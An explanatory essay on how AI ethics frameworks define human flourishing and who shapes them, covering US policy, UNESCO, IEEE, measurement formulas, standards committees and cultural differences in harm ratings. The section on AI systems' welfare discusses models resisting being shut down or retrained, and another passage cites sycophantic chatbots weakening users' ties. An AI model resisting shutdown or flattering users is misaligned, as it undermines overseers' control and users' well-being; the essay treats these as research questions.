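Few of the guidelines defined "good". Those that did variously meant economic prosperity, peace and happiness, human flourishing or the augmentation of human senses. The guidelines also disagreed about who should benefit. Companies tended to name their customers, while other guidelines named society, "everyone", the planet or "all sentient creatures". In the invented city, the company that sells the fraud model has the city as its customer, so a promise to benefit customers would not cover any of the 40,000 claimants.

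Jobin and colleagues think the emphasis on harm may partly reflect negativity bias, the tendency to give bad things more weight than good ones. Harm is also easier to agree on, because people with different views of what makes life worth living can support a guideline against injuring people without discussing those views.

That review is now dated. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) later examined 200 guidelines from 37 countries and sorted their contents into 17 principles. This larger review cannot show whether the imbalance persisted, because it combines doing good and avoiding harm in a single principle. Another principle, "human-centredness", often served as a catch-all for whatever humans value. Nearly two thirds of the guidelines date from 2017 to 2019, so the review mostly describes the same period as the earlier one. Very few of the guidelines included children's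 rights among their values, according to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*.

More recently, an MIT project coded over 1,000 AI laws, standards and other documents. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), the project scored each document from 1 to 3 on how thoroughly it covered each of 24 kinds of risk and 14 economic sectors. Good coverage required several sentences of specific description. An analyst could use these scores to show that a law neglects a risk in healthcare, but not to learn what its drafters think better healthcare would do for people.

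### "Human flourishing" in American policy

The Republican Party's 2024 platform supported AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to sustain American dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The order defines artificial intelligence but not flourishing. It also doesn't rank the three aims, so an official could not use it to judge a system that makes American firms more competitive but their workers miserable.

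The phrase then reached NIST's AI consortium, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that do research with the agency. Wired reported in March 2025 that a new research agreement for members no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". It included a request that they prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Four months later, the White House told NIST to remove terms from its risk framework.

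A fuller definition came in August 2026 from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI* (Thayer, 2026) defines flourishing as the free exercise of a person's natural powers in pursuit of truth, love, wisdom, beauty, communion, community, peace and justice. This is close to the objective-list view of well-being, with some Aristotelian elements. Thayer argues that people can flourish only in communities and that AI policy should protect four of them: family, church, neighbourhood and nation.

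Thayer therefore wants age verification for chatbots, parental access to children's conversations with AI companions and a ban on using AI to make sexually explicit material. Thayer also says AI should assist workers rather than replace them, and should not replace people's relationships with God, their spouse, their children, their doctors or their neighbours.

Thayer's choice of four communities is open to dispute. Thayer derives them from the First Amendment, which protects religion, speech, assembly and petition but does not mention the family. To show that religious communities are essential to flourishing, Thayer cites the Global Flourishing Study, a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. People who attended services at least weekly averaged 7.67 for flourishing, compared with 6.86 for people who never attended. This is a correlation, and healthy people with many friends may find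 it easier to attend. The 6.86 average suggests that many people do fairly well without attending services.

Thayer writes that the state should only protect the conditions in which people can pursue a good life, not dictate its substance. But Thayer also wants AI to "encourage religious communities", which goes further than leaving people free to join them. A secular citizen would have good reason to object to this, but could not have raised the same objection to the executive order, because the order leaves unclear whether its idea of flourishing includes religious practice.

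### Other official ideas of a good life

UNESCO's member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. It is based on four values: human rights and dignity; flourishing environments and ecosystems; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. These values mostly concern how people live together, and the Recommendation lets individuals decide what to do with their lives.

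IEEE 7010, a voluntary standard from an international association of engineers, focuses more on measurement. Havrda and Rakova (2020) discuss the draft in *Enhanced well-being assessment as basis for the practical implementation*. In the draft, developers choose indicators of well-being with the help of users and other affected people, collect data repeatedly and use the results to improve the system. The data can be subjective, such as satisfaction with life, or objective, such as living conditions. Havrda and Rakova add the OECD's concern with whether natural, economic, human and social resources will last, which brings in future generations.

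The main example is an invented company that makes an AI assistant to help parents educate and entertain their children. The assistant could greatly help disadvantaged families, but it could also reduce the time parents spend with their children. Under a well-being assessment, the company would track both effects and consult parents, nurseries and local government. It would still have to decide how much lost time together to accept in exchange for better reading.

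Vatican texts start from a firmer view of what a person is. *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note from January 2025, describes human intelligence as embodied and relational, and so as more than the ability to complete tasks. Thayer quotes an encyclical in which Pope Leo XIV locates the essence of humanity in our "capacity for relationship and love". On this view, an assistant that replaced the bedtime story would take away something valuable even if the child learned to read sooner and nobody in the family minded.

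This view of the person comes from Catholic teaching, but people with other beliefs can accept some of its conclusions. For example, secular critics also worry that companion chatbots replace human relationships.

### Whether vague words replace duties

Blaszczyk (2025) warns in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* that companies and politicians can easily co-opt humanist and democratic language. According to Digital Watch's summary of the argument, *Beware the language of human flourishing in AI regulation*, officials often promise that AI will improve "quality of life", but many of their policies are voluntary or symbolic, so these promises help to preserve the status quo.

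Some evidence supports this. Corrêa and colleagues classified 98% of their 200 documents as guidelines that create no legal obligation. The NIST agreement is an even clearer case, because it dropped "AI fairness" and added "human flourishing". Researchers can test fairness in several ways, such as comparing a model's error rates between groups, but they cannot test for flourishing until someone defines it. However, the earlier wording also imposed no enforceable duties, so members lost a research priority rather than a legal protection.

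*AI Policy for Whom?*, by Ericson, Carli and colleagues, argues that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's principles put economic growth and innovation ahead of justice, equity and collective welfare. The complaint about empty words applies less well to the AI Act because it is binding law, and a company that breaks one of its bans can face a large fine regardless of the wording on human-centred AI in the recitals.

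Vague aims can also be useful, because they allow the incompletely theorised agreements that Sunstein describes. The Republican Party, the Vatican and researchers at AI companies all endorse human flourishing, but they would probably not all endorse Thayer's four communities.

This defence works best when an official must later make the vague word specific, as with "feasible" or "reasonable" in a law, so that people can challenge the result. Executive Order 14179 does not require anyone to publish a test of flourishing, so an American who thinks AI is making life worse has no decision to challenge. Blaszczyk's objection is therefore strong against the order and the consortium agreement, but weaker against a vague aim that someone must later define.

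### Measuring flourishing

In 2026, researchers at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and the consulting firm WTW proposed a way to make the word specific. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, argue that society should judge AI by its effect on six kinds of well-being: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary. They combine these into a single score,

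F = ω₁PW + ω₂EW + ω₃FW + ω₄RW + ω₅SW + ω₆PLW

in which each pair of capitals (three for planetary well-being) is the score on one dimension and each ω is its weight. The weights add up to 1. "Return on Flourishing" is the change in F divided by the cost of whatever produced it:

RoF = ΔF / C

Suppose the invented city uses this to compare two options, the AI agent that claims benefits for residents and extra staff for the benefits counter. The agent raises financial well-being by 6 points but lowers relational well-being by 2, because people stop meeting at the counter. The extra staff raise each by 3. The options cost the same and have no other effects.

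| Financial weight | Relational weight | Change in F with the agent | Change in F with the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.2 |

The agent scores higher in the first row, and the counter scores higher in the second. The agent scores higher only if the city gives financial well-being more than 5/3 times the weight of relational well-being. Ruan and colleagues call for society to set the weights through a democratic process. That is reasonable, but the formula cannot settle a dispute between people who disagree about the weights.

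The choice of dimensions is also a value assumption. Neither freedom nor knowledge has its own dimension, so a citizen who values them most cannot express this by changing the weights. Ruan and colleagues describe the list as a starting point that others can extend.

They also suggest indicators for each dimension, which involve further assumptions.

| Dimension | One suggested indicator | What someone who relies on it assumes |
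|---|---|---|
| Physical | Sickness absence | People who come to work are well |
| Emotional | Self-rated life satisfaction | People who have learned to expect little still judge their lives accurately |
| Financial | Pension coverage | Security in old age comes from savings rather than family |
| Relational | Volunteering | People with no spare time, such as carers, have weaker ties to others |
| Spiritual | Participation in religious, spiritual or contemplative practices | Taking part shows that life has meaning |

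Ruan and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They point out that greater use of support services could mean that people are struggling more or that help has become easier to get, and they recommend interpreting the indicators together. They include administrative data because surveys are slow and expensive, but some harms are hard to detect in either. They cite a 2026 experiment in which people used either a more or a less sycophantic chatbot for three weeks. Those who used the more sycophantic one became less satisfied with meeting people in person. Such a user might not report feeling lonely, because they have the chatbot for company.

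The formula's stated aim is to find an AI system's counterfactual contribution, but its expanded version uses a historical baseline, subtracting flourishing at the start of a period from flourishing at the end. If a recession began in the month the city launched its agent, the agent would look harmful even if it had kept hundreds of families out of debt. To avoid this, the city would need a comparison group, such as a similar city without the agent.

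A total can also hide a serious loss, as the agent's score does in the first row of the city's table. Ruan and colleagues want safeguards so that gains on one dimension cannot conceal serious losses on another. They describe the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a test of chatbots' answers that uses a geometric mean for this purpose. If a model scores 80 on six of the seven dimensions and 20 on faith, its ordinary average is about 71, but its geometric mean is about 66. This prevents a developer from ignoring faith, which is good if faith is part of flourishing. A developer who thinks a chatbot should stay out of religion would see the lower score as a penalty for doing the right thing.

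In the first test, the 28 models were weakest on faith, character and meaning. But a benchmark of this kind assesses only answers, and a good answer about friendship may do nothing for the user's friendships. Nobody has yet field-tested Return on Flourishing, and Ruan and colleagues do not consider it ready to be an AI system's goal.

### Training AI to help people flourish

Other researchers want to train AI systems to support flourishing. "Alignment" usually means making AI systems act as people intend, and most work on it aims to prevent harm. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposes adding "positive alignment". The paper defines this as developing AI that stays safe while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing in ways that users shape for themselves.

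They compare this to psychology, where researchers concentrated on mental illness for most of the twentieth century and needed new concepts and measures to study what makes a life go well. Similarly, a chatbot could refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. Training a model on users' preferences does not solve this, because people often prefer flattery to the truth.

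They also argue that safety work reflects values its practitioners don't acknowledge. Developers train models to refuse to help build a bomb, and few people object. The same models may help someone run a factory farm more efficiently, although many people think factory farming is deeply wrong. A developer who treats the first request as a safety issue and the second as ordinary business has made a judgement about whose suffering counts.

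Their proposals cover the whole development process. Developers could add more examples of good advice and of different ethical traditions to the training data, instead of only filtering out bad material. They could train models to represent conflicts between values, such as honesty and comfort. A model with a long memory could also track a user's long-term goals and sometimes question a request that conflicts with them.

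To find out whether this works, researchers would track users' independence, skills and resilience over months or years. In the meantime, they could use quicker measures, such as whether an AI system helps someone finish a task while teaching them to do it alone. These measures favour the adviser that explains benefits rules over the agent that claims everything automatically. That suits a claimant who wants to understand the system, but growing independence is the wrong measure of success for a seriously ill claimant who just wants someone else to deal with the forms, as some may.

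The main objection is paternalism. Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid it by distinguishing guidance that users have authorised from goals that someone else imposes on them. For example, a user who asks a model to discourage late-night shopping has consented to the model refusing to help them shop at 2 a.m. Other users could choose a model that simply follows instructions.

This is a good answer for people who make a choice, but someone who never opens the settings gets whatever the developer chose. Laukkonen and colleagues want many institutions and communities to adapt models for their own users, so that no company's view becomes the default everywhere. But communities can be paternalistic too. A religious school, for example, could adapt a model in a way its principal considers good for pupils but a gay pupil finds harmful.

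They concede that alignment always involves some cultural point of view, which many people will find unhelpful or even harmful. They don't settle who should decide what flourishing means or who should be accountable if a model undermines it. Their strongest point is that companies already make these choices when they train a chatbot to be agreeable, and that stating the aim would at least let users dispute it.

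### Future people, animals and ecosystems

Most frameworks are about people alive now. Mentions of anyone or anything else often come under sustainability, a principle that appeared in only 14 of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed. Corrêa and colleagues define it as covering future generations, the environment and the well-being of non-human life. Under that definition, a guideline about the electricity use of data centres and one about the suffering of chickens would count as supporting the same principle.

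These interests can conflict. Suppose conservationists use AI-guided traps on an island to kill rats that eat a rare seabird's eggs. This helps the ecosystem and future people who would like to see the bird, but it harms the rats. A framework that mentions only "sustainability" leaves the conservationists to decide whether the rats matter.

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Moral Consideration of Nonhumans in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a 2021 paper by Andrea Owe and Seth Baum, who looked for texts that value non-humans for their own sake. They found that 76 of the 84 sets of principles from the earlier review gave no attention to non-humans. More sets mentioned sustainability (14) than gave attention to non-humans (eight), probably because people can support energy efficiency purely for human benefit.

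Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, reports a higher range from several reviews, with 16–26% of guidelines addressing non-human life, sustainability or ecosystems. Most of these guidelines present nature as valuable mainly because it is useful to people. Pérez-Ortiz wants developers to treat ecological limits as design constraints and to consider effects beyond the immediate task. Self-driving cars, for instance, can reduce emissions from driving by an average of 21%. But people may travel more when driving takes less effort. With manufacturing and extra journeys included, self-driving electric cars may produce about 8% more emissions than ordinary electric ones.

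That argument can succeed without giving nature any value of its own, since climate change also harms people. The case for animals is different, because a factory farm can be profitable and popular with customers while the animals suffer. Laukkonen and colleagues therefore want developers to weigh human prosperity against animal welfare explicitly, though they don't say how much animal suffering would outweigh a human benefit such as cheaper food.

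The EU has taken a small step towards counting animals' interests. Developers can sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. An appendix to the code's safety and security chapter lists "non-human welfare" among its examples of risks to consider. Every signatory to the chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-human welfare is not one of them, so a developer could consider animals briefly, decide that the risk is not systemic and take no further action.

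Animals and people who have not been born cannot challenge that decision, so an affected-person right, which people can invoke for themselves, does not help them. A framework can protect them only by giving an agency a duty to do so or by allowing someone else to act for them, such as an animal charity or a commissioner for future generations.

### AI systems themselves

Some philosophers think that AI systems could eventually have interests of their own. Owe and Baum found that some chapters in two academic collections on AI ethics gave dedicated attention to AI systems, but none gave it to animals or ecosystems. Official texts are more cautious. UNESCO's Recommendation advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality, so that people and organisations remain responsible for what the systems do. A system could still have interests without being a legal person, as many animals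 do.

Companies disagree about whether the interests of AI systems count. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that Anthropic would prohibit "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models from 12 November. The rule covers only extreme cases and exempts research, dark fiction and ordinary frustration. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and cannot suffer. In December, TechSpot reported that he had called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", saying that models will become very hard to control if they learn in training that their welfare matters.

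The disagreement is partly about how much evidence is enough. If Anthropic's rule only stops a few users from tormenting a chatbot for fun, even a small chance that the chatbot can suffer could justify it. The same small chance would not justify a rule against retraining or switching off models, because such a rule could endanger people. Laukkonen and colleagues cite researchers who recommend precaution about AI sentience, but precaution could support either side, depending on whether someone worries more about a suffering machine or an uncontrollable one.

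Suleyman objects that even mild protections have a hidden downside. Anthropic's rule applies to users and need not be part of a model's training, but future models could learn about it from news reports in their training data. To test whether this matters, researchers could train two copies of a model, only one of them on documents stating that its welfare is important, and compare how often each resists being shut down. The result would help researchers judge how risky such protections are, but it wouldn't show whether either copy can suffer.

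## Who takes part in writing the frameworks

Most people affected by AI can write to a regulator, unlike animals, future generations and AI systems. Governments often invite comments on their plans, and standards bodies invite experts to sit on committees. Researchers have used the records to count participants, usually by type of organisation. We can therefore learn how many companies answered a consultation, but not how many of the people who answered had lost income because of an algorithm.

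### Comments on the US AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI Action Plan, in which it later told NIST to revise its risk framework. NITRD, a federal programme that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and irrelevant submissions.

Individuals sent about 93% of the submissions, according to *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), an analysis by IFP, a Washington think tank. Around 95% of the individuals wrote about AI and copyright, and many were worried about artists. IFP judged over 90% of individuals' comments to be very short and "non-substantive". It focused on 721 submissions from organisations and used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from them.

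*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a language model to sort the same comments into three groups, with 16 from Big Tech, 249 from Small Tech (including venture capital firms) and 9,318 from civil society. It discarded the other 485. The civil society group makes up 97% of the sorted comments, but it includes individuals, governments, trade associations and big companies outside the technology industry, such as JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. Both the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for business, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights are in this group.

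Deciding which comments are substantive also requires a value judgement. Carvão and colleagues discarded a comment that called AI "a huckster scam", understandably, because it gave officials nothing to act on. They kept 463 other comments that made no detailed recommendations. Many of these comments described AI companies' use of creative work as theft. An artist who writes that a company copied her drawings has reported a harm, even if she proposes no policy.

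Neither analysis traced comments to changes in the plan. *AI in every home*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compares the comments with the plan and finds that the White House went further than commenters had suggested in speeding up permits for data centres. Organisations had made 1,129 recommendations about infrastructure, so many of them probably liked the result. But President Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI before anyone commented, so the White House might have written the same passage without reading the responses.

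### The committee writing Europe's AI standards

Once the European Commission has approved a harmonised standard for the AI Act, regulators presume that a company following the standard complies with the rules it covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are drafting these standards in a joint committee, JTC 21. The Act requires the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions to be "acceptable", but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, doubts that technical standards will resolve the legal and political questions that such wording leaves open.

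CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to compile one for *Bias baked in* (2025), mostly by searching LinkedIn. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16%) and 13 from civil society (9%). The group could not confirm every membership, and the Commission told it that the committee had more than 200 experts. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act also have a commercial reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn, which could inflate their share.

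The European Commission initially acknowledged that most of the experts came from industry. But in February 2026 it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. It cited a questionnaire whose results are behind a login, and said it had no official statistics.

Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants on the campaigners' list called themselves independent, the corporate share would fall from 55% to 38%. The Commission did not explain how the questionnaire classified consultants, who do not have to declare publicly which clients they represent.

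National delegations vote on the standards, and each takes its position from a committee at home. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society, as did about 4% of the French committee's. EU law gives four organisations a right to take part on behalf of consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, but they cannot vote. They have some influence in other ways. The small-business organisation runs the working group on risk management, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group that tries to make the committee more inclusive.

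Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, asking that the Commission publish committee members' affiliations and meeting minutes. The Commission replied that releasing working documents would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. It also argued that its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI companies, whose expertise the committee needs. That is a good reason not to exclude them, but the Commission could disclose who employs each member without removing anyone. The Ombudsman found no maladministration but asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

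### NIST, Australia and Colombia

NIST reports that more than 240 organisations from private industry, academia, civil society and government contributed to its risk framework over 18 months, but it does not say how many came from each group. It has published the feedback it received, so a researcher could classify the contributors and compare their requests with the final text.

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) similarly grouped respondents to consultations in Australia and Colombia by how the respondents described themselves or their organisations. Australia received 510 submissions on responsible AI in 2023 and published 447 of them. Colombia received 73 responses to its AI roadmap in 2024.

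| | JTC 21 (143 people found) | Australia (447 submissions) | Colombia (73 responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, consultancies and trade bodies | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 16% | 15% | 58% |
| Civil society | 9% | 15% | 4% |
| Government | Not listed separately | 1% | 11% |
| Individuals | Not listed separately | 36% | 1% |
| Other | 20% | 3% | 1% |

None of these categories identifies people whom AI has harmed. An official report on Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully used automation to reclaim welfare payments, came out during Australia's consultation. Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have encouraged people to respond, but we can't tell from the count whether any of the 161 individuals had received a Robodebt demand. Colombia asked respondents about their ethnicity, disability and sex, which could at least help officials notice who was missing.

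Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry said it had incorporated relevant contributions, but the document kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. Australia took five months and published a response linking public concerns to planned measures, including a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno conclude that neither government was truly responsive. That seems a little harsh on Australia, since they trace the expert group to the submissions, although setting up the group did not itself change any rules.

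### Barriers to taking part

Colombians had just over a week to respond. The ministry did not attach the draft to its announcement, and at least one respondent had trouble finding it. Taking part in JTC 21 is difficult because the work takes years. One expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months to get access to the documents, while some colleagues had been writing standards for two decades.

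Attempts to save time can also make it harder for newcomers to join. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the delayed AI standards (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), these included small drafting groups of already active experts and the option of publishing a standard without a final formal vote.

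Experts typically pay their own travel costs, and national standards bodies charge membership fees. A multinational can afford to join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. The EU tries to compensate with grants, including an average of €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC. The grants cover work on all kinds of standards, from toys to machinery, so only part of the money is available for AI.

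Language can exclude people even when they have time to take part. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked for comments on AI models that anyone can download. Its request contained nine main questions and 52 sub-questions, which seemed to confuse some respondents. Australia provided more background material in its own consultation, but much of it was written for readers who knew the basic concepts of AI governance. Someone who reads little English would have found either consultation even harder.

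Officials may also give less weight to people who describe an experience in ordinary words. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites a survey of 115 former US environmental regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. A claimant who can describe what it was like to miss the rent is unlikely to have data to submit.

People who overcome these barriers may find that others have already chosen the questions. More than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled existing international ones, and company employees had edited six of the seven international standards for which the campaigners could identify an editor. Colombia's ministry had consulted academics and industry leaders before it invited the public to comment.

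Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe the same problem in AI companies' experiments with public input, which often cover one feature or policy but not the companies' commercial aims. If the invented city asked claimants only whether the cut-off should be 80 or 90, it would have decided to stop people's payments before hearing from them. Cohen and Suzor therefore want people to be able to organise and challenge decisions outside the consultations that powerful institutions control.

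### Attendance and influence

One of JTC 21's main disputes suggests that companies' values did not prevail in the committee, despite these counts. According to an expert who took part, big American technology companies pushed to use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, to meet the Act's requirement for a quality management system. ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation using the standard. Under that definition, a company could weigh harm to people's rights against its own profits, whereas the Act addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

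The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission ruled the standard unsuitable. The companies that wanted it were well represented but still did not get their way, though they may have gained time. The dispute delayed work on quality management by over a year, and late standards were one reason the EU gave for postponing the Act's high-risk duties. Some of the campaigners' interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay.

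Companies also disagree with one another. In their comments on the US plan, Anthropic wanted the government to require tests for national security risks, while IBM preferred voluntary assessments. The investment firm True Ventures called algorithmic impact assessments a "gut punch to startups". Meta opposed export controls on openly released models, while Anthropic wanted to restrict the spread of powerful models. Grouping them all as "industry" hides these disputes. Still, Carvão and colleagues found that most wanted light regulation, and IFP found that the developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid discussing ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

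Studies of American rule-making give mixed evidence on whether public comments influence the rules. Tran and colleagues describe research by Susan Yackee and others, who found that agencies respond to comments and that businesses have disproportionate influence on the final rules. But a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in roughly two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, perhaps to show a court that they considered them.

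Tran and colleagues' study covers 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. In comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This counts against the theory that companies influence regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. However, the researchers first excluded 10,452 short comments, about 80% of them from individuals, so their finding mostly concerns people and organisations with the resources to write at length. Written comments also leave out private lobbying. Lobbying registers can show who sought to influence officials, but they rarely show what anyone said.

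More seats for advocacy groups would not necessarily give affected people a voice. Trade union confederations represent people as workers and consumer organisations represent them as shoppers, but those roles may have no bearing on the case of a claimant whose benefits have been suspended. Even sympathetic outsiders can misjudge what claimants want, just as people not receiving benefits misjudged how much recipients trust AI. Cohen and Suzor similarly argue that members of citizens' panels often lack both the authority and the knowledge to speak for absent people.

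But a committee is unlikely to weigh a harm that nobody mentions. The expert who described the dispute over risk also said that nobody had challenged ISO's definition in the international committee, where insiders say almost everyone comes from big technology companies. The challenge came in JTC 21, which has a wider membership. This only suggests that membership matters, because JTC 21 was also writing standards to support a law, and the expert thought this was what made people notice the problem.

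The comments on the US plan show more clearly how participants affect which harms are recorded. Thousands of people complained about the use of creative work, so no analyst could miss the subject, even though the complaints were short and many were anonymous. HMRC's staff, by contrast, agreed the change to their travel-data checks among themselves. A claimant from Northern Ireland could have warned them about the land border. HMRC might still have gone ahead, but it would have known that the flight records were incomplete when deciding whether to suspend payments there.

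## What interviews, surveys and experiments show about people's priorities

People who answer a consultation or join a standards committee have chosen to take part, and most had the time and money to do so. Researchers can instead decide whom to ask and ask everyone the same questions. This lets them hear from people who would never write to a ministry, although the researchers still choose the questions.

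### Five common values in ten countries

Many AI frameworks include commitments to privacy, transparency and fairness but don't address whether these words mean the same thing everywhere. For *Lost in Translation*, which shares its title with Aaronson and Moreno's study of consultations, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Ghana, Bangladesh, Jamaica, New Zealand and France. Each expert knew both AI and a particular culture well. In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked them to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context".

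Privacy usually means a person's control over their own data, but some of the experts described it as something that families and communities manage together. One said that in Māori culture "we talk about us, rather than I", and complained that privacy laws recognise only individuals. This view is close to the relational accounts of a good life, such as Ubuntu. In the invented city, a suspended claimant might prove her entitlement with bank statements that also show her sister's debts and her mother's rent. Her consent may seem to be enough if privacy belongs to individuals, but if it belongs to the family, the city has also intruded on her sister and mother without asking them.

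Developers often treat transparency as disclosure, such as publishing a description of how a model works. The experts cared more about whether people could question a system and had reason to trust it. One expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool predicted rain. Nobody could explain, so the farmers became uncomfortable about sharing their data. A technical paper on weather models would probably not have reassured them.

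When discussing fairness, the experts talked more about access and representation than about equal results. One said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". The city's fraud model could wrongly suspend the same share of every ethnic group and so pass a common statistical test of fairness. But if claimants could appeal only online, these experts would still call the scheme unfair to people without internet access.

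The participants were researchers, founders and other professionals, not a sample of the communities they described. A Bangladeshi farmer may disagree with a Bangladeshi academic about what farmers want. The question also encouraged participants to describe their cultures as distinctive, and only two of the 14 were based in the United States or Europe, so we cannot tell how far Western views differ. Someone in London, for example, might also object if a brother handed over the family's medical records. The interviews do show that a framework can promise privacy and still leave out part of what some people mean by it. Researchers would need a much larger sample to learn how many people share that meaning.

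### How much people disagree about harm

Larger samples of people have answered a narrower question, whether a particular AI output is harmful. Developers pay people to rate a model's answers and then train the model to produce answers that get better ratings. The raters' idea of harm therefore affects the answers every user gets.

Two older datasets let researchers study who these raters are. DICES (2023) collected safety ratings of chatbot conversations from people in the United States and India. PRISM (2024) recruited people in 75 countries, though over 40% of them were in the United States or Britain (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026). PRISM's participants rated their own conversations, so researchers can rarely compare two people's views of the same answer. To solve this, researchers building newer datasets show the same material to many people.

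| Dataset | Raters | Items | Average ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-990 (2023) | 119 | 990 conversations | 52 |
| PRISM (2024) | About 1,300 | About 7,500 conversations | 1 |
| DIVE (2025) | About 640 | 1,000 images with their prompts | 32 |
| PluriHarms (2026) | 100 | 150 prompts | 100 |

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity to rate images for the DIVE dataset. The raters scored how harmful each image was on a five-point scale. Agreement was low, at 0.24 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

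Much of that disagreement was within groups. A randomly chosen woman gives a higher harm score than a randomly chosen man with a probability of 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. A Black rater gives a higher score than a White rater with a probability of 0.57, the largest gap between ethnic groups. That probability falls to 0.53 when raters judge how harmful *other people* would find the image, so they seem partly aware that others see things differently.

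Small average differences can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated safety checks with five raters, a typical number in practice. Panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged as biased 24 to 28 images that panels of everyone else passed, about 6% of the 450 images in the bias category. The researchers had chosen images that divided earlier raters, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary outputs.

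Two people's ratings may differ because their values do, or because one of them misread the question or would have answered differently the next day. To separate these, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed eight datasets with a model of this form:

H_ij = β₀ + culture_i + demographics_i + u_i + v_j + ε_ij

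H_ij is the rating that person i gives item j, and β₀ is a baseline. The next two terms are the effects of the person's cultural region and of their age, gender and ethnicity. u_i is how strict the person is in general, v_j is how harmful people generally find the item, and ε_ij is whatever remains, including noise. If culture made no difference, adding the culture term would not improve the model's fit more than expected by chance.

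Including raters' culture in the model improved the fit in six of the eight datasets, even after the researchers accounted for demographics. But on average, culture explained less than 5% of the differences in strictness between raters. Harm ratings therefore do differ across cultures, but these differences are small compared with those between people from the same culture.

Saakyan and colleagues also estimate that roughly 10% of items are "culturally sensitive", meaning that one group of countries would judge them unsafe and the others would not. They sorted countries into four groups, by whether people hold more traditional or more secular values and whether they put more weight on survival or on self-expression. For two groups, A and B, an item's score is

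S = P(most of A would call it unsafe) × P(most of B would not)

and the item counts as sensitive if S is above 0.5. In one example, an online comment attacks the Roman Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries called it harmful, and none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. With these two groups alone, S is about 0.98.

The score is less convincing when few people have rated an item, and the method accepts groups of three. If every rater in such groups had a 30% chance of calling an item unsafe, regardless of culture, the method would still label about 17% of items culturally sensitive. Most of the datasets have many more ratings per item, so chance will play a smaller part, but it could account for some of the 10%. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, Saakyan and colleagues' estimate falls to about 3%.

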